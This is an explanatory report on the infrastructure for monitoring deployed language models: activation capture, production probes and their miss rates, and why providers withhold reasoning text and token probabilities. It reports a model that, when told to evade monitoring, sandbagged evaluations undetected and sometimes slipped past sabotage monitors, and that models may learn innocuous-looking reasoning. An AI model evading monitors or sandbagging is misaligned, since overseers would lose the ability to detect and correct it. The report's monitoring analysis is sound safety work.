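**Splitting across chips.** A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds a slice of every layer and the chips regularly combine their results. A copy taken before they combine is incomplete, and copying from every chip afterwards duplicates the data. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes capturing the residual stream of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion weights spread over eight chips. The company's engineers copied it just after the chips had combined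 their results, so they did not have to reassemble it.

Serving software usually stores numbers at reduced precision, in 2 bytes or fewer each. Rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions, and that order can change with the number of requests processed together in a batch. The same request can therefore produce slightly different activations when the batch size changes. Compressing the weights to 1 byte or less each changes the activations further.

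### How much there is to store

Take an illustrative model with 70 billion weights and 80 layers, each of which outputs 8,192 numbers per token at 2 bytes per number. One copy of every layer's output comes to

80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.3 MB per token

or 1.3 TB per million tokens. A token of English is about four characters long, so the record is over 300,000 times as large as the text. It also leaves out everything computed inside the layers. If each layer has 64 attention heads, the attention tables for a single input of 8,192 tokens come to

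80 × 64 × 8,192² × 2 bytes ≈ 690 GB

Half of that is empty, because tokens cannot look ahead, but the other half would still fill more than four chips with 80 GB of memory each. For the same input, the options range from impossible to trivial:

| What to keep for one 8,192-token input | Size |
|---|---|
| All attention tables | 690 GB |
| Every layer's output for every token | 11 GB |
| One layer's output for every token | 134 MB |
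| The tokens themselves, at 4 bytes each | 33 KB |
| One layer's output for the last token only | 16 KB |
| One probe score per token | 16 KB |

In a real case close to the third row, Goodfire saved the internal states from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking for 3 billion tokens. They took about 33 TB after compression, or 11 KB per token, compared with 16 KB per token without compression for one layer of the illustrative model.

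Moving the data is as hard as storing it. Goodfire's system processed 14,000 tokens a second on eight chips. At that speed, the illustrative model would produce about 18 GB of layer outputs every second, all of which would have to leave the chips without delaying the next token. Yu and colleagues measured the slowdown when the connection can't keep up. A small set of capture points added 13% to 32% to the running time while a model was reading prompts, which is when it produces activations fastest. With all 325 points switched on, including the attention tables, the model took roughly seven to eight times as long.

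It is often cheaper to keep the text and recompute the activations when somebody needs them. In models of this kind, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so an engineer who has the complete prompt, reasoning and answer can feed them back in as one input and recover the original activations, apart from rounding differences. Random sampling doesn't prevent this, because the text already records which tokens were chosen. Recomputing is also faster than generating the text, because the model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one by one. Goodfire used this approach for its 3 billion tokens. It works only while the provider still has the exact weights and the complete text, and it comes too late to stop a harmful answer.

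### Reading activations without storing them

A monitor that has to act during the run can read the activations as they appear and keep only a score. The simplest monitor is the linear probe. For an input of *n* tokens with activations **x**₁ to **x**ₙ at one layer, it computes

score = (1/*n*) Σⱼ **w** · **x**ⱼ + *b*

and raises a flag if the score passes a threshold. Each token needs one multiplication and one addition for each of the 8,192 numbers, so about 16,000 operations. The illustrative model itself needs roughly two operations per weight, or 140 billion per token, which is more than eight million times as many. Even a probe that reads all 80 layers needs only 1.3 million. A separate monitoring model with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion.

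Google has put probes into the public versions of its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks and compared them with Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a monitor. The table shows some of their test results.

| Monitor | Missed: short attacks | Missed: attacks in very long inputs | Missed: attacks over several turns | False alarms: ordinary short requests | False alarms: ordinary long requests |
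|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The linear probe did fairly well on short inputs but missed nearly all harmful text in long ones. It averages over every token, so 100 harmful tokens in a million contribute only a ten-thousandth of the average. The attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily, but it was trained only on short inputs and failed in much the same way. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute it.

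Training directly on long inputs also worked, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations of million-token prompts did not fit in the chips' memory. The same storage problem also limits how well developers can train a probe.

The selected probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to look innocent, twice the rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also wrongly flagged 6.7% of legitimate cybersecurity questions, compared with 14.1% for Flash. A false-alarm rate of 0.7% means 7,000 false flags per million ordinary requests. Kramár and colleagues therefore suggest screening requests with the probe and having a language model check the doubtful ones. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either monitor alone, although the uncertainty ranges are wide.

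Anthropic built a system on the same principle and measured it on real traffic. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate models to check conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the main model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version in which a linear probe checks every conversation first and sends suspicious ones to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of requests to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. False alarms therefore affected at most one request in 2,000, and presumably fewer, since some flagged requests were probably harmful. The new system's added cost was 3.5% of the previous generation's.

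Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to defeat the whole system and found one serious weakness, but none found a method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. That is a good result for the system, though it doesn't show how much the probe contributed. In a separate test on about 7,000 recorded attacks, a probe alone did almost as well as the small external classifier but flagged more harmless scientific questions.

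Anthropic's best probe read every layer and performed worse with fewer layers, so the serving software has to make all of them readable while the model is generating text. The software doesn't have to store them, because the probe updates a running average after each token and carries forward only that number, whereas a full record would take megabytes.

A score like this measures only what the probe was trained to detect. If the newspaper's helpline gives a wrong voting deadline, a misuse score won't help the engineer find out why. The engineer would need the activations themselves, or the text and weights to recompute them.

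### Tools that restore access

Several groups have built tools that read activations inside fast serving software. The fastest tools replace the Python hook with a copying operation inside the model, which the serving program records in its CUDA graph and repeats on every replay. The operation copies activations into reserved memory on the chip, and a separate process moves them out while the model works on the next token. Yu and colleagues' tool, DMI-Lib, lets the operator choose whether the model waits or the tool stops recording some requests when that memory fills up.

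| Tool and task | Compared with | Slowdown | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch hooks, seven points per layer | Hugging Face software without capture | 34–60% | Yu and colleagues |
| NNsight, same task | Same | 54–71% | Yu and colleagues |
| DMI-Lib, same task | Same | 0.4–6.8% | Yu and colleagues |
| TransformerLens, changing one layer | vLLM | 443% longer between tokens | Blum and colleagues |
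| NNsight, same task | vLLM | 154% longer between tokens | Blum and colleagues |
| OrigaMI, same task | vLLM | 1.2% longer between tokens | Blum and colleagues |
| Language Model Security Modules, running a safeguard | vLLM | At most 4% lower throughput | Zhang and colleagues |

In every comparison, the winning tool's developers took the measurements, and the tasks, chips and baselines differ between comparisons, so the exact ranking of the fast tools means little. The gap between fast and slow tools is large enough to be credible despite these problems. NNsight and TransformerLens are research tools that let people examine almost anything in a model, and their developers had less reason to care about speed.

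The older tools are also getting faster. *vLLM-Lens*, a plug-in released through a UK government code repository, ran about 20% slower than plain vLLM when it saved one layer for every token, and 10.6 times as fast as the version of NNsight then available for vLLM. Its developers say a newer version of NNsight is about as fast as vLLM-Lens on a single chip. Yu and colleagues found an early version of another plug-in, vLLM Hook, unusable because users waited 10 to 15 times as long for the first word even under light load. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the November 2026 version works inside CUDA graphs by default and adds only a small delay.

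Even the attention weights can be recovered in part. Ko and colleagues save two of the inputs to attention and recompute the weights afterwards for the heads that matter. Blum and colleagues modify FlashAttention to keep every weight above a chosen threshold. The weights in a row add up to one, so with a threshold of 0.01 no row can keep more than 100 weights, however long the input is. Their change lowered throughput by 5.2%, compared with 19.9% for recomputing the scores.

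More elaborate instruments still add substantial overhead. A sparse autoencoder, which translates activations into a long list of features that people can often interpret, takes far more computation than a probe. In Blum and colleagues' tests, running one on each of five layers made users wait 13.5% to 42.8% longer between tokens. On a larger model, a set of five used 11.5 GB of memory on every chip, which left room for fewer simultaneous users. OrigaMI can switch such instruments on and off without restarting the service, so a provider could keep them ready and use them only when something looks wrong.

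Monitoring must be reliable as well as fast, because an optimisation can skip a monitor without causing an error. Zhang and colleagues' system therefore checks that every planned reading took place for each request, and refuses the request if one is missing. When they removed the capturing code from a running service, the system refused all 384 test requests. With their probes in place, harmful answers from a small Qwen model on one standard test fell from 39.4% to 3.3%, while wrongful refusals on another rose from 0.8% to 3.1%. The system does not yet support models split across several chips, which rules out the largest ones. *vLLM-Lens* supports these models but reads only the residual stream. Support for large models matters because some findings, such as a model's awareness that it is being tested, have appeared in very large models and not in smaller ones.

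All these tools need the model's weights. A deployer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can use them. For example, *Rogue AI agents and the call for white box monitoring* describes classifiers that read such a model's internals just before a tool call and estimate how risky the action is. A newspaper that buys its model through an API can't use any of these tools, even if they improve.

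The US National Science Foundation funds the National Deep Inference Fabric, which *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) presents as a way for researchers without the hardware for a large open-weight model to study its internals remotely. *eDIF* (2025) describes a trial of a European counterpart. The service was stable, but users complained of long waits to download activations, as expected from the storage calculations.

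### Whether a probe survives compression or an update

A probe depends on the exact numbers that its model computes. Changing the serving software but not the weights seems to have only a small effect on the probe's scores. Zhang and colleagues note that a score can shift slightly depending on the other requests in the batch, which can reverse a decision only when the score is very close to the threshold. vLLM has a mode that removes this effect for some models, but that mode runs more slowly.

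Compression is a bigger change, because rounding the weights alters the activations in every layer. A compressed model usually gives much the same answers as the original, so the pattern that a probe detects probably survives. The probe's scores could still shift enough that the old threshold produces more misses or false alarms. There seems to be little published evidence either way. *vLLM-Lens* ran three lie-detection probes on a version of the 745-billion-weight model GLM 5 stored at one byte per weight, but its published figures give only the time this took.

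If an update changes the width of a model's layers, the old probe cannot run, and somebody will notice. If the width stays the same, the probe will keep producing scores, but they may no longer mean anything. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) concludes that fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, removes safeguards that rely on a model's internals. That judgement concerns people who retrain a model to defeat its safeguards, and Ansari did not test it by experiment. A routine update might do much less damage.

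Developers already treat these instruments as specific to one model. A sample settings file for vLLM Hook lists 41 attention heads to watch in one IBM model, and the list would be meaningless for any other model. Anthropic did its probe research on Claude Sonnet 4, but the system that guards Sonnet 4.5 reads the newer model's own activations.

Refitting a probe takes little work if the provider has kept its labelled examples. The provider can run them through the compressed or updated model, save the activations from the layers the probe needs, retrain the probe and set a new threshold on held-out examples. The activations should come from the serving software rather than research code, so that the probe's training data reflects any rounding or missing parts of the residual stream.

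## Why providers withhold reasoning text and token probabilities

Where customers no longer get reasoning text and token probabilities, the main cause is the provider's policy. Providers have a good practical reason not to keep activations, which are very large, but reasoning text and token probabilities take up little space. Ten thousand tokens of reasoning come to about 40 KB, and the model has to generate them anyway. The probability of each chosen token adds one number per token. Anthropic and Google have both shown developers raw reasoning in the past, and OpenAI and Google have both returned token probabilities through their APIs.

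### How the reasoning text disappeared

OpenAI has hidden its models' raw chain of thought from users since September 2024, when it released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. In the announcement, OpenAI said it had made this decision after weighing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning. It still does not return the raw reasoning of its GPT-6.2 models, and it provides summaries only on request.

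Google let developers read the raw reasoning text for longer. By early 2025 it had stopped sending the text through its API but still displayed it in AI Studio, a website where developers try out Gemini models. In May 2025 it replaced this display with summaries and also began sending summaries through the API. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a Google product manager pointed out that this was an improvement for API customers, who had been getting no reasoning at all.

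Anthropic withdrew reasoning text in stages, according to its *Building with extended thinking*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, returned its full reasoning. In May, the Claude 4 models returned a summary instead, with more detail in the first few lines. In spring 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview returned no reasoning text by default. Customers could still request a summary, but Mythos Preview's summaries lacked the detailed opening lines.

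The newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, still leave the reasoning text empty by default, and Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no display setting returns the raw chain of thought. Customers can't reliably get around this by asking the model to write out its reasoning in the answer, because several recent models may refuse, and the API labels such refusals "reasoning_extraction".

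### What a response contains now

The three providers have ended up with similar designs. The table combines the current OpenAI and Anthropic documentation with Google's *Gemini thinking*.

| Provider | Readable reasoning | Encrypted copy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, recent Claude models | None by default. A summary on request, which a different model writes. | In a field called "signature". |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 | None by default. A summary on request, for which the customer may first have to verify its organisation. | In a field called "encrypted_content", when OpenAI does not store the conversation. |
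| Google, Gemini | A summary, depending on the settings and on how much the model reasoned. | In a field called "signature". |

The provider sends an encrypted copy because the model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a task, and the customer's software often stores the conversation. Suppose the newspaper runs its voter helpline on Claude Opus 5.5, and a reader asks about a registration deadline. After some reasoning, the model requests a page from the state's website. The newspaper's software receives this request with a reasoning block that contains an empty text field and a long encrypted string. It fetches the page and sends everything back, leaving the block unchanged. Anthropic's server decrypts the string and restores the original reasoning to the model's input so the model can continue. The server ignores anything the newspaper writes in the empty text field.

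The newspaper therefore holds a complete record of the reasoning but can't read it. This encrypted block may be the only record, because some customers have an agreement under which Anthropic stores nothing after it returns the response.

Providers also restrict what customers can do with these blocks on newer models. An engineer at the newspaper might want to know whether a badly worded instruction caused a wrong date directly or through its effect on the reasoning. The obvious test is to change the instruction, keep the reasoning fixed and see whether the answer changes. On the latest Claude models, changing an instruction makes every later reasoning block fail a check, and the API may reject the request. From GPT-6.2 on, OpenAI drops the reasoning if the customer has edited anything before it. The engineer can still rerun the whole request with the new instruction, but the model will write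 new reasoning, so the two effects can't be separated.

Encrypted reasoning blocks from Claude Fable 5.2 and three other recent models work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one, and OpenAI discards reasoning that comes from another organisation. An outside evaluator who receives the newspaper's files therefore can't use their own account to replay the conversation with its original reasoning.

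A model's response can include very little information for diagnosing an error. In March 2026 a developer posted the complete output of a GPT-5.2 request in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. The model had multiplied 674 by 324, spelled out the result and counted the letter "h" in it. The multiplication was correct, but the model counted four when "two hundred eighteen thousand three hundred seventy-six" contains five. Its list of words left out "eighteen". The reasoning summary and token probabilities were empty and the reasoning itself was encrypted, so only OpenAI could investigate why the model missed that word.

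The developer had asked for a summary but got none because of a fault. Someone replying in the thread reproduced the fault on three models with the "concise" setting, while the other settings still worked.

When providers do return summaries, some are more useful than others for checking the answer. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the model finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the summary lists every division, so a reader could spot a mistake. In OpenAI's example, the user asks for the capital of France. The summary contains a remark that the answer is well known, followed by thoughts on how brief and charming the reply should be, which would not help a reader notice a wrong answer.

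### Token probabilities as a warning sign

A deployer can use token probabilities to decide which answers to check. If the helpline gives two deadlines, for example, the newspaper can add up the logprobs of the tokens in each date, which is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities.

| Answer | Month | Day | Sum | Probability of the whole date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline A | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.07 | 0.93 |
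| Deadline B | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.91 | 0.40 |

The model gave deadline B a much lower probability. To find out whether low scores predict errors, the newspaper has to compare past scores with the correct dates. Suppose it checks 600 old answers and finds 10 errors among the 500 that scored above 0.8 and 40 among the 100 that scored lower. At those rates, staff who check only the low-scoring answers will catch 80% of the errors by reading a sixth of the answers.

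A developer in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* had used logprobs to judge answers based on retrieved documents, and lost access to them when switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini. According to a reply, OpenAI had not offered logprobs for any reasoning model since o1-preview. Developers did get some logprobs from GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. One of them reported in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* that several of these models returned the probability of the chosen token but produced a server error when asked for two or more alternatives.

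The strongest models no longer let developers turn reasoning off. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, supports neither that setting nor logprobs. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove logprobs from any request that uses reasoning, but doesn't explain why. Smaller models such as GPT-6 Luna can still run without reasoning.

Google's record is less consistent. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced logprobs for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for businesses, and said the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". From 24 October, logprobs requests to the Gemini 2.5 models failed, according to developers in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, who could find no announcement of the change. The feature later worked again on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest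 Gemini models*, could not get it from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash and asked whether this was a bug or a decision. A safety check that depends on such a feature can stop working without warning.

Reasoning also makes the probabilities of the final answer less informative. If a model is uncertain between October and November during its reasoning but concludes October, the final answer repeats that conclusion, and "October" may get a probability close to 1. The uncertainty appears in the probabilities of the reasoning tokens, which a provider can't release without revealing much of the hidden text.

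The newspaper can instead ask the same question 20 times and count how often each date appears. If the model gives one date 73% of the time, that date will usually appear in 13 to 17 of the answers. This method also captures uncertainty in the reasoning, but it costs 20 times as much and gives only a rough estimate.

### Copying by competitors

Distillation means training one model on the output of another. The full reasoning gives the new model steps to imitate as well as a final answer. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told VentureBeat that competitors can use reasoning text to train smaller and cheaper models (*Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*).

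OpenAI removes encrypted reasoning when a customer switches to another model family, a weaker model or another organisation, and describes this as one of its "safeguards against distillation". Presumably the worry is that somebody could move an encrypted block into a new conversation and get a model to reveal its contents.

Developers on Google's forum suggested ways to limit copying without hiding the reasoning text from everyone. One group of replies in *Massive Regression* proposed that Google detect suspicious use automatically, show reasoning only to customers with verified billing accounts, or display it only on the website and not through the API. Google had taken the last approach until May 2025. Each would make large-scale copying harder, though a determined competitor could still open accounts under other names or write a program to copy text from the website.

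It is unclear how much secrecy protects providers. VentureBeat also describes experiments in which models trained on false reasoning and correct answers learned to solve problems as well as models trained on carefully chosen reasoning. If that holds widely, the reasoning is less useful to a competitor than providers fear, and the answers, which every customer can see, are more useful. Providers still have a commercial reason to withhold the reasoning, because they can't take it back once a competitor has it. That reason is much weaker when the request comes from an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement and needs a few hundred transcripts.

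### What token probabilities give away

Token probabilities carry a different risk, which Charnock and colleagues raised: they can reveal parts of a model's architecture. The last step of the model explains why. It multiplies the final list of activations **h** by a fixed table of weights *W* to get the scores **z** for all tokens:

**z** = *W* **h**

If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and its layers output 8,192 numbers, *W* has 100,000 rows and 8,192 columns. Every list of scores the model can produce is a weighted sum of those columns. An outsider who collects 10,000 complete lists will find that at most 8,192 are independent and that the rest are weighted sums of these. The number of independent lists reveals the width of the model's layers. Logprobs differ from scores by the same amount for every token in a list, so using them raises this number by at most one.

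The attack requires complete lists of token probabilities, or enough separate requests to reconstruct them. The newspaper's warning sign requires only the probability of each token the model chose. A provider that returned only those probabilities would reveal far less, so the risk is a better argument for limiting access to token probabilities than for removing it.

### Harmful text, speed and candour

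Anthropic says it returns summaries of reasoning to prevent misuse, but does not specify the misuse, which could be distillation, harmful content or both. Reasoning can contain harmful material that the answer leaves out. For example, a model might recall how to make a poison before it decides to refuse, and a user who could read the reasoning would have the instructions anyway. Claude's API can also return separate encrypted blocks for passages that Anthropic has removed for safety. Because Anthropic can remove dangerous passages individually, the risk of harmful content does not by itself require hiding the rest of the reasoning.

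Anthropic says it leaves out even the summary for speed, because the answer starts to appear sooner when the server doesn't have to send any reasoning text. The model still does the same amount of reasoning, and the customer pays the same price for it. Google made a similar point about its consumer app, where very few people read the reasoning. These are sensible reasons for a default setting, but they don't explain why a developer who is willing to wait can't have the full text.

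When OpenAI announced o1, it argued that reasoning is useful for monitoring only if the model writes it freely. The company therefore did not want to train the reasoning to follow policy or please users. It also did not want to show users reasoning without that training, so it hid the text. Showing the reasoning would put the company under pressure to train away rude or alarming remarks, and a model might then learn to write harmless-looking reasoning without changing its behavior.

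OpenAI still aims not to grade reasoning text during training. It has disclosed that it accidentally graded the reasoning text of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, and found no clear evidence that this made the text harder to monitor.

Withholding reasoning text has not been enough to keep it informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its reasoning text than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write down incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. These results come mostly from tests that told the model to hide its behavior, and OpenAI found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

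The argument also depends more on training than on secrecy. A provider could publish the reasoning without training on it, if it trusted itself to withstand the complaints. Sharing the reasoning with a few auditors would create little pressure to train on it.

### What developers lost

The best record of the cost to customers is the reaction to Google's change. Ji_LingXuan, in *Massive Regression*, wrote that the detailed text had helped with understanding results, debugging prompts and learning what the model could do. The post received 107 likes. Others described more specific uses:

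- One developer read the reasoning to see how the model had broken down a request, then corrected the misreading in the next prompt.
- Another wanted to know when thousands of tokens of failed attempts were still helping the model and when they were only distracting it, so as to delete them.
- Several valued its frankness. The reasoning might note that the user was plainly wrong and then plan a polite reply, and the polite reply was all that remained after the change.
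- One pointed out that customers could no longer check the reasoning they were paying for. (OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens in each response, but the customer has to take the figure on trust.)

Google conceded much of this. In one reply in *Massive Regression*, it accepted that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed for debugging. The product manager, whom VentureBeat identifies as Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind, wrote that the value of the raw text was clear and that Google could explore restoring it in AI Studio. He called the summaries "purely cosmetic", meaning that the model still reasoned in full and performed no worse. That answers a complaint about quality, but it doesn't help somebody trying to find a fault. Kilpatrick also thought raw reasoning might become a "critical requirement" for all AI systems as models take more steps on their own.

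Google also promised developers early notice of future changes. Its current API documentation describes two fields for each step of reasoning, an encrypted signature and an optional summary, and neither contains the raw text.

The thread is good evidence that some developers relied on the reasoning but weak evidence of how much they lost, because the people who posted were the ones who cared most and nobody measured how long it took to find faults before and after the change. Kambhampati doubts that most users could understand the raw text. He told VentureBeat that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, wrote 30 pages of "pseudo-English" to solve a simple planning problem, and suggested that a cleaned-up explanation may serve ordinary users better. Reasoning that does not reflect what the model computed can also mislead developers. But developers who find the text unreadable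 can ignore it or have another model search it, and they lose that choice when the provider withholds the text.

### Who still reads the reasoning

Providers keep the raw reasoning text for their own use. OpenAI writes in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. According to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors all internal runs of Astra and similar models from start to finish, including the chain of thought. Before the release, it also ran a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of Codex, its coding agent, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

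With Astra's release, OpenAI extended the monitoring to outside customers whose models use tools, which it says takes significant computing power. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the system reviews the model's reasoning and actions for signs that an agent has misread its instructions in a risky situation, such as when it could delete data. If the system finds a problem, it can alert the customer, and for some types of request it can stop the conversation. Because the review runs alongside the agent's work, the damage may already have happened by the time the system finds a problem.

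Suppose an agent at the newspaper deletes part of the archive and OpenAI's monitor raises an alert. The newspaper receives identification numbers for the request and, at most, a description of the category of concern, which OpenAI says is not a transcript or a full report. Customers whose data OpenAI does not retain may not even get the category. OpenAI warns that its monitor can flag legitimate work, so the newspaper has to judge whether the alert was right by comparing its own tool records with what it had asked for. It has less evidence than the monitor had because it cannot see the reasoning that led to the alert.

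This arrangement still protects the newspaper better than no monitoring. It also shows that OpenAI considers the reasoning worth paying to read at scale and can do so without exposing the text to competitors. But customers depend on the provider to decide what counts as a problem, and a monitor for dangerous agent behaviour isn't designed to flag a wrong voting deadline.

### Models that anyone can run

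This secrecy doesn't apply to a model that somebody runs on their own machines. *What is reasoning* explains that the model is trained to put its reasoning in a separate part of the output, which it opens with a special sequence of tokens. A closed provider's software then withholds that part, but a deployer who has the weights can save all of it.

OpenAI's API has a field for raw reasoning text, which a reply in *Purpose of response.reasoning_text* says is for gpt-oss, OpenAI's model with downloadable weights. Deployers can also get token probabilities if they run a model with Hugging Face's widely used serving program. *Add scores output from TGI* explains that adding one setting to a request returns the log probability of every token in the answer. To get log probabilities for the prompt, the deployer must also set an option when starting the program.

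The newspaper could therefore run its helpline on such a model and keep the full reasoning and probabilities for every answer. It would have to pay for the hardware or find a hosting company that passes on the reasoning text. VentureBeat describes businesses as choosing between a top-performing but opaque model and a more transparent one. One developer in the Google thread had already decided that DeepSeek R1 was the more valuable of the two. Switching models doesn't help someone who wants to know why Claude gave a wrong date, because another model's reasoning explains only that model's answers.

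### Partial access

A provider can also offer full reasoning to some customers by private agreement. In earlier documentation, Anthropic told customers who needed the full reasoning of Claude 4 models "in rare cases" to contact its sales team. It did not publish the conditions or the price. Such an agreement could suit a bank or a hospital with a large contract, but a small newspaper or a nonprofit that tests models' answers about elections would have little bargaining power. Anthropic's newer statement is that no display setting returns the raw text. This does not rule out a private agreement, but a customer should get one in writing before relying on it.

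Anthropic has also added progress updates, short notes that some models write between tool calls about what they have just found and what they will do next. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model reports that a program never renews an expired login and names the file it is about to change. These notes help someone follow the work, but the model writes them for a reader and the customer receives only a summary of each, so they are closer to a user-facing explanation than to the raw reasoning.

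The encrypted blocks would allow the provider to release reasoning text case by case. After a serious error, the newspaper could return the block for that answer and ask the provider to release the text, either to the newspaper or to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. One transcript is of little use for training a rival model, and the provider could remove any dangerous passage first. This would work only if the newspaper had saved the block and the provider could still decrypt it.

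## What logs and version records remain after release

A newspaper that can't read its model's reasoning can still trace many faults through its own logs. To explain why an answer gave the wrong deadline, it needs to know what went into the answer and which version of each component produced it. The provider holds some of this information, and much of the rest is lost within weeks or never logged.

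### What it takes to reconstruct one failure

Suppose the voter helpline gives a reader in Michigan a deadline that is a week late. An engineer would want these records:

| Record | What it can settle | Who can keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete input, including hidden instructions and fetched pages | Whether the model had the right date in front of it | Deployer |
| Output before and after filtering | Whether a filter removed or changed something | Whoever runs the filter |
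| Tool calls and results, with times | Whether a search failed or returned the wrong page | Deployer, or the provider if the tool runs on its servers |
| Permissions: who asked for an action and which rule allowed it | Whether the agent exceeded its authority or had too much | Deployer |
| Versions of the instructions, search index and filter | Whether something changed before the fault began | Deployer |
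| Exact model version and settings | Whether the model itself changed | Provider, and the deployer if the provider reports them |

The search index is easy to overlook. It stores each passage in the newspaper's archive as a list of numbers produced by an embedding model. The same model has to convert the reader's question so that the helpline can find the closest passages. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that version management tools don't check whether the index and the embedding model match. If somebody updates the embedding model but keeps the old index, the search still returns passages without an error, but they may be the wrong ones.

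A model's name doesn't identify everything that affects its answers. A provider can compress the weights or change the serving software without changing the model's name. In the Claude Code case, the bug that discarded earlier reasoning was in the tool around the model, so a record of the model version alone would have shown no change.

Assistants with long-term memory also need a record of where each memory came from. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) warns that one interaction can influence an assistant's behaviour long after the original context has gone, and recommends labelling each stored memory with its source. The label helps only if the source still exists. If the newspaper deletes conversations after 90 days but the assistant keeps its memories for years, an engineer may find a false memory and be unable to trace its origin.

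### Three changes in two weeks

Cesarano and Monperrus illustrate the problem with an invented assistant that searches a collection of documents and starts to give worse answers. In the same two weeks, its operators rebuilt the search index after an update to the embedding model, tightened a filter and edited the model's instructions. Their dashboards show normal speed and few errors because the system still returns plausible text. The records don't link each answer to the versions that produced it, and nobody measured the quality of the answers before the changes. The operators therefore can't tell which change to undo, and may not notice the problem until complaints accumulate.

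Cesarano and Monperrus propose tagging every response with identifiers for the model, instructions, index, filter and sampling settings. Suppose the newspaper does this, makes the same three changes to its helpline, and later checks 400 answers from each combination of versions:

| Index | Filter | Instructions | Wrong answers out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | 8 |
| New | Old | Old | 9 |
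| New | New | Old | 30 |
| New | New | New | 29 |

The errors jump when the new filter is introduced, so the filter is the most likely cause. The timing doesn't prove it, because readers may have begun asking harder questions on the same day. To test it, the engineer can rerun the failed requests with the old filter and everything else unchanged. If the answers then give the right dates, the new filter caused the errors. If two changes cause the errors only in combination, the engineer may have to try all eight combinations of old and new versions, several times each because the model's answers vary. These tests require the saved inputs and working copies of the old components.

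A dated list of changes would be simpler than a version tag on every response, but less reliable. Operators often send only part of their traffic to a new version at first, so two users may get answers from different versions in the same minute.

The tags take up almost no storage. A common type of digital fingerprint takes 32 bytes, so five of them take 160 bytes per answer, or 160 MB per million answers. Keeping the full text of a million requests at 10,000 tokens each would take about 40 GB. It is harder to make sure that every component gets a new identifier whenever anyone changes it, even for a one-word edit to the instructions. Cesarano and Monperrus write that mainstream serving software does not tag responses in this way. A deployer can add tags for its own components but depends on the provider for the model's tag.

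### Model versions that change or disappear

A provider can replace a model without changing the name that customers use to request it. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a 2023 comparison in which GPT-4's accuracy at recognising primes fell from 84% to 51% in three months. OpenAI offered dated versions of GPT-4 at the time, and the comparison used two of them, so Cesarano and Monperrus overstate this case when they say that customers had no earlier version to go back to. But a customer who had requested plain "GPT-4" could have received the new version without asking for it.

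A fixed, dated version solves this problem until the provider retires it. After that, the newspaper can no longer rerun a failed request, even if it has kept the full input. Only the provider can, if it still has the weights. It can't recreate lost weights by repeating the training, because small differences in timing and rounding add up over millions of steps and produce different weights.

Storing an old model's weights costs much less than keeping the model in service. The illustrative model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB at 2 bytes per weight, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. It would need at least two chips with 80 GB of memory each to answer customers' requests, even if hardly anyone used it. A provider could therefore stop selling a model but keep its weights and serving settings, and reload them to investigate a serious failure.

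A deployer that stays on a fixed version keeps the old model's faults while other customers get the corrections. When that version is retired, the newspaper has to retest its instructions and filters on a replacement that may be very different.

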